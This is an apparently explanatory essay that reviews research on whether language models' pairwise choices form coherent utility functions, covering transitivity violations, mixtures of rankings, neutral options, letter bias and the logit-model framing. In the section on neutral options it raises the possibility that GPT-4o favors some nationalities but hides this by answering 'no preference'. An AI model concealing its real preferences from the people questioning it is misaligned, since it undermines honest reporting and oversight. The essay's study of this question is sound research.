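Some shortfall is inevitable in a finite sample, so they needed a baseline. They scored each item by its average share of wins and fitted a curve that predicts each choice from the difference between the two items' scores. The curve could have any shape as long as a larger difference never made a win less likely. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and measured the shortfall in each.

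The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The real shortfalls were still larger when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately, so averaging over prompts wasn't the only cause.

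The excess varied a great deal. It was typically 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, too small to matter in practice, but about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. With thousands of comparisons, a statistical test can detect departures from a single ranking that would hardly affect any prediction.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". A language model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, so its answers might resemble the votes of a divided group. In their statistical model, each answer comes from one of several components. Component k applies with probability π_k. It then either tosses a fair coin, with probability α_k, or follows a Bradley–Terry model with its own scores θ:

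P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk)) ].

The researchers held out one fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, several components predicted the held-out choices at least as well as one. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas.

The estimated number of components differed widely between models and tasks. For the car dilemmas, it was almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one for Gemma 4 31B, whose single ranking favored children and pregnant women. For jokes, Gemma 4's estimate was about three. The estimate for people's answers to the car dilemmas was between two and three. Their largest component resembled Gemma 4's ranking, and the next largest ranked doctors and executives above children. These answers came from many people, so the components may come from different groups of people rather than conflicting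 rankings within one person.

The factual tasks suggest that multiple components needn't represent multiple values. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it 3rd in two components and 41st in the main one. The model has inconsistent information about the city's size, not competing values, and inconsistent moral choices could have a similar origin.

Having several rankings also doesn't explain some of the violations. On the half-lives task, OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess of violations of any model with a reported figure, yet its answers needed only one component. Gemma 3 12B needed only one component for three of the four tasks and still had more violations than noise would explain. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't separate several rankings from noise that affects related items together.

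### Does this refute the Thurstonian model?

Chawla and colleagues present their result as evidence against every model with one score per item and random noise, including the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted in *Utility Engineering*. They state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which is correct under their definition because it requires the noise to have the same distribution for every item. But the model in *Utility Engineering* lets each outcome have its own variance, and a single very noisy outcome can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

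Suppose that a fall in global poverty has a mean utility of 1 and a pet parrot has a mean of 0, both with a variance of 0.5. A rise in interest rates has a mean of −0.5, but its utility varies widely with the economy that the model assumes, so we give it a variance of 15.5. The Thurstonian formula then gives:

| Comparison | Difference in means | Standard deviation of the difference | Probability |
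|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in poverty over parrot | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Parrot over rate rise | 0.5 | 4 | 55% |
| Fall in poverty over rate rise | 1.5 | 4 | 65% |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last probability to be at least 84%, but it is only 65%, even though the fall in poverty has the highest mean and the rate rise has the lowest. This violation comes entirely from unequal noise around a single ranking, so a large average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity doesn't refute the Thurstonian model.

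Violations of weak or moderate stochastic transitivity would refute the utility model, because it always satisfies both. It satisfies the weak version because the outcome with the higher mean utility always wins more than half the time. For the moderate version, let a, b and c be outcomes in descending order of mean utility. Let z_ab be the mean of the utility difference between a and b divided by its standard deviation, and define z_bc and z_ac in the same way. The standard deviation for a and c is never larger than the sum of the other two, so z_ac is at least as large as a weighted average of z_ab and z_bc, and therefore at least as large as the smaller one. A higher z means a higher probability, so p_ac can't be lower than both p_ab and p_bc.

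*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) draws the same distinction in economic theory, where one family of choice models corresponds to the moderate condition and a more restrictive family to the strong one. Researchers could therefore test the Thurstonian model fairly by rerunning the analysis by Chawla and colleagues with the moderate condition instead of the strong one. A pattern of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 would be evidence against the model. So would the cycle involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman if it persisted in a larger sample, but that cycle is one example from 19,600 possible sets of three, chosen because it was striking.

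The results from Wasson and colleagues are a more direct challenge. Each draw of utilities in a Thurstonian model puts the outcomes in order, so the model is a mixture of rankings. It can't exactly reproduce any of the 47 sets that failed the mixture test, including the 23 that fit a single ranking. Ordinal utilities can represent those 23 sets, but the distances in a Thurstonian model would depend on an account of the choice frequencies that is at best approximate. Nobody has shown that this problem also affects the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, which differ from one another much more than seven moral violations of similar severity do.

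### Why the studies disagree about mixtures

The model from Chawla and colleagues combines Bradley–Terry components with a fair coin toss. Each of these is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random, so the full model is also a mixture of rankings and must satisfy the triangle condition. But Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings fit only 13 of 60 sets, fewer than a single ranking did.

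Much of the conflict comes from different standards of success. Chawla and colleagues tested whether several rankings predict new choices better than one, which they can do without predicting them exactly. Wasson and colleagues required a mixture of rankings to match all 21 probabilities almost exactly, but required a single ranking only to get the direction of every choice right. Single rankings scored higher on that test, but this doesn't mean that a single ranking predicts the probabilities better.

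Pooling may explain more of the evidence that models mix several rankings. Chawla and colleagues checked for violations within each wording and order, but they fitted their mixtures to answers combined across four wordings and both orders. If each wording led the model to use a different ranking, the combined answers would look like a mixture even though the model used only one ranking per prompt. When Wasson and colleagues combined their own data, four of their five models also fit a mixture.

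Another difference is that several models in the study by Chawla and colleagues reasoned in writing before choosing, while those in the moral study had to answer at once. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the axioms for choices between gambles, including transitivity, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning. Written reasoning could make a model apply one standard more consistently, but it could also make its choices vary more if the model settles on a different consideration each time. Running both analyses on the same answers, with and without reasoning, would separate these explanations.

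### Are people any more consistent?

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In 1969, Amos Tversky reported experiments in which people's choices seemed to form cycles. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) note in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* that researchers have regularly documented violations of transitivity since then. But many apparent cycles could come from ordinary variation in people's answers. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reexamined Tversky's data and other evidence, and argued that there was still no unambiguous case of intransitive preferences in individuals.

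Later work mostly supports this. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations as relatively scarce across many datasets. Wasson and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found transitivity in human moral judgments as well, using the same seven principles they gave to the language models.

Choices can be erratic and still be transitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the triangle condition to people with damage to a part of the brain involved in valuing options. The participants chose between pairs of items, with five items in each category and up to 15 choices per pair. Their choices varied, but in a way consistent with switching between rankings.

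These findings make the models in the moral study look less consistent than people, but the tests weren't equally strict. Fifteen choices can measure a probability only in steps of about seven percentage points, so researchers who study people have to allow for sampling error. A person with true probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.92 would usually pass such a test because the violation is too small to detect. A language model with the same probabilities fails when researchers read them directly. A fair comparison would apply the same margin of error to both, or report the size of each violation along with the number of sets that fail.

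## Is a model that cannot decide indifferent?

In a forced-choice experiment, a model's choices can violate transitivity by forming a cycle, but they cannot violate completeness, because the model has to answer "A" or "B". Its answers to each pair either favor one option or split evenly, and researchers record an even split as a tie. A model with no view about a pair would still produce one of these results.

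Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might not decide between some outcomes, which would make its preferences incomplete, but their question format cannot record this. They use average confidence as a proxy for completeness. It rises with MMLU scores (correlation 0.87), which they interpret as a form of emerging completeness.

Confidence measures decisiveness, which is different from completeness. Completeness allows ties, so a chooser who found all outcomes equally good would have complete preferences and very low confidence. A decisive chooser may also have no preference. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* that someone who doesn't care whether a phone case is tangerine or pewter need not pick each color half the time, and could pick pewter every time.

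### Four explanations of an even split

Suppose a model picks x in 10 of 20 answers and y in the other 10. There are at least four possible explanations:

- *Exact equality.* The two outcomes have the same value for the model.
- *No comparison.* Neither outcome is better, but they aren't equal either. People sometimes describe a choice between two very different careers this way.
- *A difference too small to register.* One outcome is slightly better, but the model's choices don't respond to such small differences.
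- *A letter habit.* The model answers "A" whatever "A" stands for, so each outcome wins when it comes first.

A letter habit is compatible with the other three explanations, because a model that can't decide still has to print a letter. The habit could also override a real preference.

Averaging over the two orders hides whether a model picks at random or habitually picks "A". A model that picks at random splits about 5–5 in each order, while one with the habit picks "A" 10–0 in both, but the average is 50% either way. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose or say they are picking at random, so their formula includes a probability that the model picks at random. But it has only one such probability for each component, so it can't identify which pairs a model was unable to decide.

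### Does "always A" express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model is indifferent between two outcomes when its choice depends on the order in which they are listed. In their examples of pairs where neither outcome won 70% of the answers, GPT-4o often leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly toward "B". They suggest that each model has learned to use one letter as a placeholder when it has no preference. As evidence, they show that across many models, fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better after averaging over both orders.

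The better fit shows that averaging removes a distortion, but averaging would also improve the fit if a letter bias were hiding small, real preferences. Suppose that without labels, a model would pick x over y 62% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.5. Add a bias of 2 toward "A" to the log-odds, and the model picks x 92% of the time when x is option A and 18% when x is option B. The average is 55%, which looks close to a tie, although the underlying preference hasn't changed.

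*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the same compression toward 50% in experiments where models chose between texts, and uses log-odds as a check. In the example above, the log-odds are 2.5 in one order and −1.5 in the other, which average to the original 0.5. This correction needs token probabilities or a large sample, because ten identical answers out of ten give infinite log-odds.

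Buchanan and Foster found that position mattered mainly when two options were close in utility. Both explanations predict this. A model would use a placeholder only when it had no clear preference, and a constant bias would change the answer only when the preference was weak.

Some evidence suggests that letter habits are at least partly a plain bias. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews studies in which the bias depends more on the letter than on the position and varies between models. One study found a lean toward "A" across 43 models. Another found that reordering the options cut performance by 13% to 75%. Performance tests have right answers, so a letter habit there can't express indifference between outcomes, though it might still be a response to not knowing the answer. The effects can be very large. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, the order of the texts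 decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. Reversing the order also changed most of the moral rankings that Wasson and colleagues examined.

### Three thousand dollars or a car

Mazeika and colleagues illustrate their argument with a choice between money and a car. When the sum was $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. With other sums, swapping the labels didn't change its choice. It chose the car over $1,000, and it chose $10,000 over the car. Its tendency to answer "A" therefore doesn't determine all of its answers, and the amount of money affects its choice. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it is indifferent between the car and $3,000.

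Philosophers test this kind of conclusion with the *small-improvement test*. Suppose someone can't choose between a career in law and a career in music, and then the salary in law rises slightly. If the careers were exactly equal before, the person should now choose law, so if they still can't choose, the careers weren't equal. The philosopher Joseph Raz called this pattern the mark of incommensurability.

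If a model values the car and $3,000 exactly equally and prefers $3,100 to $3,000, it must also prefer $3,100 to the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders when choosing between the car and $3,100, it would not value the car and $3,000 equally.

The published example has no such intermediate sums, so the band of undecided sums could be a few dollars wide or cover almost everything between $1,000 and $10,000. If more money is always better, an ordinary utility function allows only one sum to have exactly the same value as the car. The Thurstonian model has the same restriction, because its predicted frequency crosses 50% at a single sum. Giving the car a large variance makes the crossing gradual, but it can't produce a flat stretch at 50% with unanimous choices on either side.

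### Thresholds and incomparable options

A wide band wouldn't prove that the model can't compare money with cars, because the model might just ignore small differences. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the example of 401 cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the last. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighboring cups and has no preference between them, but strongly prefers the first cup to the last. This means that having no preference isn't transitive, although preference is.

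Luce called this structure a *semiorder*. It has a utility function u and a fixed threshold δ, and the chooser prefers x to y only when

u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that a finite set of preferences has such a representation if no option is preferred to itself and two further conditions hold:

1. If a is preferred to b, and c to d, then a is preferred to d or c is preferred to b.
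2. If a is preferred to b, and b to c, then for any other option d, a is preferred to d or d is preferred to c.

The last condition can distinguish a fixed threshold from incomparability. Suppose a model picks $3,200 over $3,100 and $3,100 over $3,000, but can't decide between the car and any of these sums. With a fixed threshold, $3,200 would be more than two thresholds above $3,000, so the car couldn't be within one threshold of both. A fixed threshold therefore can't explain the band. The model might be unable to compare the car with these sums, or its threshold might be larger when the options are very different.

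Numbers can still represent preferences like these, but one number per outcome is no longer enough. In a semiorder, each outcome gets an interval of length δ, and the chooser prefers x to y when x's interval lies entirely above y's. If the threshold varies between outcomes, the intervals can have different lengths. To represent incomparable options more generally, we can use a set of utility functions, where the chooser prefers x to y only when every function gives x a higher value.

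For example, one utility function might value the car at $2,000 and another at $6,000. Both rank the car above $1,000 and below $10,000, and both rank $3,100 above $3,000. But the first ranks $3,000 and $3,100 above the car, while the second ranks them below it, so the model has no preference between the car and either amount. The model has a range of prices for the car, but a Thurstonian fit would still give a single mean.

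Some theories of rational choice allow an agent to be unable to decide between two options without being indifferent between them. In the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, two options can both be acceptable because they are incomparable, without being equally good. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, notes that such a theory falls outside any framework that ranks options by a single number.

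### An experiment with gradual improvements

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the experiment closest to a small-improvement test on language models. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 ladders after checking, among other things, that GPT-5.5 could put the versions in the intended order. Each model then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each version of one outcome over one statement.

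Ajayi and colleagues counted a curve as coherent if the win rate never fell as the outcome improved. GPT-5.4 met this standard on 41.3% of the curves without written reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. They conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

Their measure counts reversals, so it doesn't directly test completeness. If a model answered "A" in both orders for all seven versions, the curve would stay at 50% and count as coherent, even though six improvements had failed to settle the choice. If the model chose at random instead, the win rate would almost certainly drop at some point, and the curve would count as incoherent. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which should make random choices rarer.

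Researchers could run a better test on the same data by counting how many successive versions stay near 50% against the same statement, and checking whether the model reliably ranks those versions against each other. Three clearly ranked versions that all tie with one statement would rule out a fixed threshold.

### What happens when models can answer "no preference"

A more direct approach is to let the model decline to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) did this for comparisons between lives in different countries, giving GPT-4o every pairing of the 11 countries in *Utility Engineering* in both directions. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time. On a four-point scale without that option, it favored some countries over others. The paper averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange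 rates, so its ranking of countries isn't a replication of the ten-to-one figure.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers largely result from the question format. On this reading, GPT-4o treats the lives as equal, and a forced choice makes it fall back on some irrelevant association. But GPT-4o may instead favor some countries, with the neutral option letting it give the socially acceptable answer. Mazeika and colleagues anticipate this possibility, writing that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright.

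Ren and colleagues provide evidence that forced choices can create a pattern where no preference exists. They told five open-weight models to answer as a user with no preference on some matter, such as color. They then changed an unrelated trait, such as the user's attitude to risk. In 38% to 76% of 477 test cases, depending on the model, this shifted the choice on the original matter by more than 15 percentage points. Yet when asked about the user's preference, the models correctly reported that there was none. The test concerned an imaginary user's preferences rather than the models' own, so it shows only that a model can report neutrality honestly and still choose systematically when forced to.

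In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both readings. They asked 24 models to choose between abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave a neutral answer in 48.2% to 100% of cases. The researchers then ranked the values using only the decisive answers and compared this ranking with forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 when the abstract questions also forced a choice. Forcing a choice on the abstract questions had apparently added noise.

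But many models also gave mostly neutral answers to the dilemmas when allowed to, and the correlation then fell to around zero or below. The forced choices had revealed information about the models' priorities that the neutral answers hid. That information may have come mainly from the dilemmas with a clear answer, since the ranking combines thousands of choices.

Models don't always take a neutral option. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) let models flip a coin to decide which of two patients would receive a kidney. Models chose the coin flip much less often than people did, and alternatives such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information" made little difference. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, so a model could find a reason to choose. Lives described only by country offer fewer reasons, and an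 explicit preference between nationalities is harder to defend.

To separate the two readings of GPT-4o's answers, researchers could vary the number of lives, both with and without a neutral option. Suppose the model favors country X over country Y in forced choices between equal numbers of lives:

| Explanation | 100 in X or 110 in Y, forced choice | 100 in X or 110 in Y, neutral option available |
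|---|---|---|
| Lives are equal and nationality only breaks ties | 110 in Y | 110 in Y |
| The model values lives in X much more | 100 in X | 100 in X, or "no preference" if it hides this |
| The model doesn't compare lives across countries | no stable prediction | "no preference" |

If nationality only breaks ties, a small difference in the number of lives should override it. The ten-to-one exchange rate that Mazeika and colleagues report is far too large for a tie-breaker, but they derived it from fitted utilities, not from this test. If GPT-4o still answered "no preference" with 100 lives on one side and 1,000 on the other, that answer couldn't mean that it valued every life equally.

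The experiment would also need comparisons with an obvious answer, such as 100 lives or 1,000 lives in the same country, because a model given the option not to decide may choose it even when the answer is clear. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave models incomplete lists of another agent's preferences and asked which of two items that agent preferred. Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize pairs for which the list was insufficient, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer when the list was sufficient.

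## When do choice frequencies tell us more than a ranking?

In the earlier example, a model picked a fall in global poverty over a pet parrot 75% of the time, and the parrot over a kayak 60% of the time. The higher frequency for the first pair suggests a larger difference in value.

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, turned this idea into a definition. For them, u is a utility function only if, for any four options,

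P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d),

where P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b. The differences in utility must therefore come in the same order as the choice frequencies. If a rich enough set of options meets this standard, the utilities form an interval scale, and the researcher needs no gambles or ratings.

### Scores from log-odds

The Bradley–Terry model is the simplest way to turn frequencies into differences. Each option has a positive strength γ, and its chance of winning is proportional to that strength:

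P(a, b) = γ(a) / [γ(a) + γ(b)].

An option with strength 3 beats an option with strength 1 in 75% of choices. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) defines an option's utility as the logarithm of its strength, u = ln γ. Dividing the probability of a win by the probability of a loss gives the odds, γ(a)/γ(b). Taking logarithms then gives

ln [P(a, b) / P(b, a)] = u(a) − u(b).

The 75% win rate implies a difference of ln 3, or about 1.10, and the 60% win rate implies a difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Under this model, the first difference is 2.7 times as large as the second.

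As in the Thurstonian model, the zero and the unit of the scale can be chosen freely. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets the zero by making the scores sum to zero.

The unit comes from an assumption about noise. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the noise in each comparison has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than a normal distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula, including one that sets the scale of this noise to 1. The ratio of 2.7 depends on the shape of the noise distribution, but not on the zero or the unit.

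### How much the noise curve matters

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, and B beats C 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1 for each pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add, which means the odds multiply. A should therefore beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94.1% of the time. Under the equal-variance Thurstonian model, an 80% win rate implies a gap of 0.84 standard deviations. The gap between A and C is then 1.68, so A should beat C 95.4% of the time.

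With 20 answers, the two models predict 18.8 and 19.1 wins for A over C. A researcher would need more than a thousand answers to tell the models apart reliably from this pair alone. Yet the models can disagree considerably about how far apart options are, as the following comparison shows. Its unit is the distance between two options when one is chosen over the other 75% of the time.

| Frequency of a win | Gap in the Bradley–Terry model | Gap in the equal-variance Thurstonian model |
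|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 |

For frequencies between 60% and 90%, the two curves give nearly the same gap between the options. At 99.9%, one curve gives a gap more than a third larger than the other does.

### The quadruple condition

Some tests don't require a noise curve. If u(a) − u(b) is at least as large as u(c) − u(d), we can add u(b) − u(c) to both sides, and u(a) − u(c) is then at least as large as u(b) − u(d). Under Davidson and Marschak's definition, the frequencies must follow the same pattern:

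if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).

This is the *quadruple condition*. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1958 that it guarantees a utility function of this kind if the set of options also has no gaps. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) states this second requirement precisely. If a beats b with probability at least π and c with probability at most π, then a must beat some option with probability exactly π. Sums of money come close to meeting this requirement, but a fixed list of 500 outcomes doesn't.

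Under Debreu's conditions, researchers can measure the noise curve instead of assuming it. They could look for a chain of outcomes in which the model chooses each outcome over the next 60% of the time. The steps are then equal in utility, and the choice frequencies for outcomes two, three and four steps apart show the shape of the curve.

A short list of outcomes determines much less. Suppose the kayak has a utility of 0 and the fall in poverty has a utility of 1. The frequencies of 60% and 75% show that the parrot is closer to the kayak, so its utility is between 0 and ½. Least-squares fits of the Bradley–Terry and equal-variance Thurstonian models both put it at about 0.29, but this precision comes from the noise curves the models assume. More outcomes would narrow the range by adding inequalities. The quadruple condition is also weaker evidence on a finite list, because it isn't sufficient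 by itself there, as Ryan notes Dana Scott showed in 1964.

The condition implies strong stochastic transitivity, so the violations that Chawla and colleagues found in open-weight models count against it too. Where they occur, a more reliable choice doesn't always mean a larger difference in utility, whatever the shape of the noise curve. The violations ranged from negligible to serious, so an interval scale may still be a good approximation for some models and tasks.

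The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use doesn't have to meet the quadruple condition, because each outcome has its own variance. But this means that choice frequencies no longer show directly which gap is larger. In the earlier example with a noisy rise in interest rates, the larger gap produced the less reliable choice. To recover the gaps, a researcher has to rely on the fitted variances and the assumption of a normal distribution.

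### Near-certain choices and yes-or-no scores

A model with an 86% chance of picking an outcome has about a 5% chance of picking it in all 20 answers. Twenty identical answers therefore fit any probability from about 86% upwards, which in the Bradley–Terry model means any difference between the two outcomes' scores from 1.8 to infinity. Distinguishing 99% from 99.9% takes about 300 answers.

Held-out accuracy can't reveal errors in these distances, because it scores a prediction of 51% the same as a prediction of 99%. *Log loss* can reveal them. It is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the fitted model gave to the answer that occurred. Suppose a pair splits 60–40. A fit that predicts 60% and a fit that predicts 99% are both correct about the winner, but their log losses are 0.67 and 1.85. A low log loss on held-out pairs would be evidence that the fit predicts how often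 each option is chosen, as well as which is chosen more often.

### Why a language model's output is a logit model

For people, the noise distribution is a guess. For a language model that answers with one token, Buchanan and Foster derive it from the way the program samples its output. If u(i) is the model's score, or *logit*, for token i and τ is the temperature, the *softmax* formula gives the token's probability:

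P(i) = exp[u(i)/τ] / Σ exp[u(j)/τ],

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. This is also the formula of the multinomial logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s to study choices among several options.

To prove the match, Buchanan and Foster give each token a random utility U(i) = u(i) + τε(i), where the ε terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. This bell-like curve has a longer tail on the right, and the chance that a draw falls below z is exp(−exp(−z)). The proof has three steps:

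1. Fix the noise of token i at some value e. Token j then loses to i if its noise is below e + [u(i) − u(j)]/τ.
2. Multiply the probabilities of this for all other tokens, since the draws are independent.
3. Average the product over all possible values of e. The integral is exactly the softmax formula.

With two tokens, the log-odds of answering "A" are [u(A) − u(B)]/τ, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the conference slides *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, Buchanan and Foster call this "a formal equivalence, not a metaphor".

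The equivalence is correct, but it applies only to tokens in a single prompt. It would also hold for a model choosing the next word of a recipe. It doesn't guarantee that a parrot has the same utility when the alternative is a kayak as when the alternative is a horse. Buchanan and Foster recognize this and treat consistency across prompts as something to test.

They also assume that the logit u is a linear function of the utility V, u = κV + ζ. Here κ is a positive constant that is the same for every prompt, and ζ is a shift that cancels when we compare two options. This assumption replaces the one about noise. If the true relationship were increasing but curved, the logits would still rank the options correctly, but equal differences in logits wouldn't mean equal differences in utility.

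Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. They modeled utility as V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ² and β measures aversion to risk. They could read logits directly from the seven open-weight models. On pairs selected to estimate κ and β precisely, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in these models' logit gaps. This is some evidence that the formula captures how far apart the options are in utility, as well as their order.

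On random pairs, the formula explained only 48% to 71% of the variation. This is partly expected if random pairs differ less in return and risk, which leaves less variation to explain. But the estimate of κ was also 7% to 47% higher on random pairs for all seven models. The selection method favors pairs with large differences, so one explanation is that logit gaps grow less than proportionally with the difference between options, which would compress the scale at large differences.

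### Temperature as a unit

Halving the temperature τ doubles all the log-odds, just as switching from meters to half-meters doubles the number for every length. A researcher can estimate only the ratio κ/τ from choices, so Buchanan and Foster keep the temperature at 1 throughout.

At the same temperature, the estimate of κ was 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. If two portfolios have the same R and one offers an extra percentage point of return, Gemma picks the one with the higher return about 81% of the time and Llama about 51%. Gemma might give returns more weight, or Llama might choose more erratically. We can't tell which from the frequencies, so a difference of one unit in Gemma's utilities isn't comparable with a difference of one unit in Llama's.

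Comparisons within a model don't have this problem. β is the ratio of the effects of risk and return on the log-odds, so the unit cancels. All 12 models had a positive β, which means they were averse to risk.

### Six tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the models' portfolio choices met six conditions for a stable utility function. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

| Condition | What the index measures | Range over 12 models |
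|---|---|---|
| Completeness | probability of answering with a valid label | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | how evenly the model splits its choices when both portfolios are identical | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | how often the model favors a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | how often a over b and b over c lead to a over c | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | whether preference passes through a tie as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 |
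| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | how stable the odds between two portfolios are when a worse third one appears | 0.122–0.920 |

Buchanan and Foster report transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000, which is correct for 11 of the models, but their detailed results also include a score of 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. They use "completeness" in a narrower sense than decision theory does, so a model that always answers "A" would get a perfect completeness score.

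The paper describes independence of irrelevant alternatives as the weakest of the six properties, although 11 of the 12 models scored even lower on reflexivity. It gives less weight to reflexivity because a model choosing between two identical portfolios gets the same portfolio whichever label it picks. For the other comparisons, averaging the log-odds over both orders of the options removed position bias.

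The models did very well on monotonicity, transitivity and continuity, which depend only on which option a model favors. They scored much lower on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which depends on how strongly a model favors that option. These results support a ranking of portfolios better than they support an interval scale.

### The red bus and the blue bus

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the ratio P(A)/P(B) to stay the same whatever other options are available. A standard example shows why this is a strong requirement. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The ratio of driving to taking the red bus must stay at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each of the three options gets one third. The requirement therefore implies that driving falls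 from a half to a third, even though the blue bus offers the commuter nothing that the red bus didn't.

More plausibly, the commuter still drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) recounts that Debreu used a near-duplicate option this way in 1960 to criticize R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which implies the fixed ratio.

The example also shows how a violation changes the recovered utilities. A logit model fitted to the original choices gives the car and the red bus equal utility. When the model is fitted to the choices with three options, the car leads the red bus by ln 2, or about 0.69, because the odds are now 2 to 1. Neither the car nor the red bus has changed, so 0.69 can't measure a fixed difference in value between them.

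With fixed logits, a softmax always satisfies independence, because the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by another. But adding an option changes the prompt, which may change the logits the model gives "A" and "B". Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others. A score of 0.920, the highest in the study, corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even split into 94–6.

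People violate the condition too. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) notes that adding near-duplicates, similar options or clearly inferior decoys changes the ratios of human choices. Programs that return probabilities for a list of options without generating text also have this problem. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes a test of one such program with 299,463 calls, in which every added option shifted the log-odds between the original two.

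Differences between models on Buchanan and Foster's index are harder to interpret because the index depends on the unit. Suppose a third option increases every gap by 10%. A gap of 1 in log-odds then grows by 0.1, which gives a score of 0.95, while a gap of 10 grows by 1, which gives 0.54. Gemma 4 had the largest κ and the lowest score, and Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest κ and the highest score. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama to have a κ of 1, 2 and 4, the versions scored 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496.

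A uniform increase of 10% would also be harmless for an interval scale, because it only changes the unit. Researchers could test whether the violations are of this kind by checking whether the ratios between gaps stay the same when the third option appears. If they don't, utilities fitted to pairs describe only those pairs and can't predict choices from a longer menu.

### Is a reliable choice a strong preference?

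Even perfectly stable frequencies might measure something other than strength of preference. Almost anyone would choose $1,001 over $1,000 every time because the comparison is very easy, even though the extra dollar matters little.

Davidson and Marschak saw this problem in 1958. If someone always chooses six cents over five, and always chooses $5,000 over nothing, their definition makes the two differences in utility equal, which they called "intuitively absurd". They limited their theory to choices with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but the same problem arises when choices are nearly certain. Suppose a language model picks $1,001 over $1,000 in 99% of cases and a car over $1,000 in 80%. The Bradley–Terry model then puts $1,001 well above the car and predicts that the language model will choose $1,001 over the car 96% of the time. We would expect something closer to 20%.

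The quadruple condition can detect this error. Since $1,001 beats $1,000 more reliably than the car beats $1,000, the condition requires $1,001 to beat the car at least half the time. If it doesn't, no utility function can make the differences in utility match the choice frequencies.

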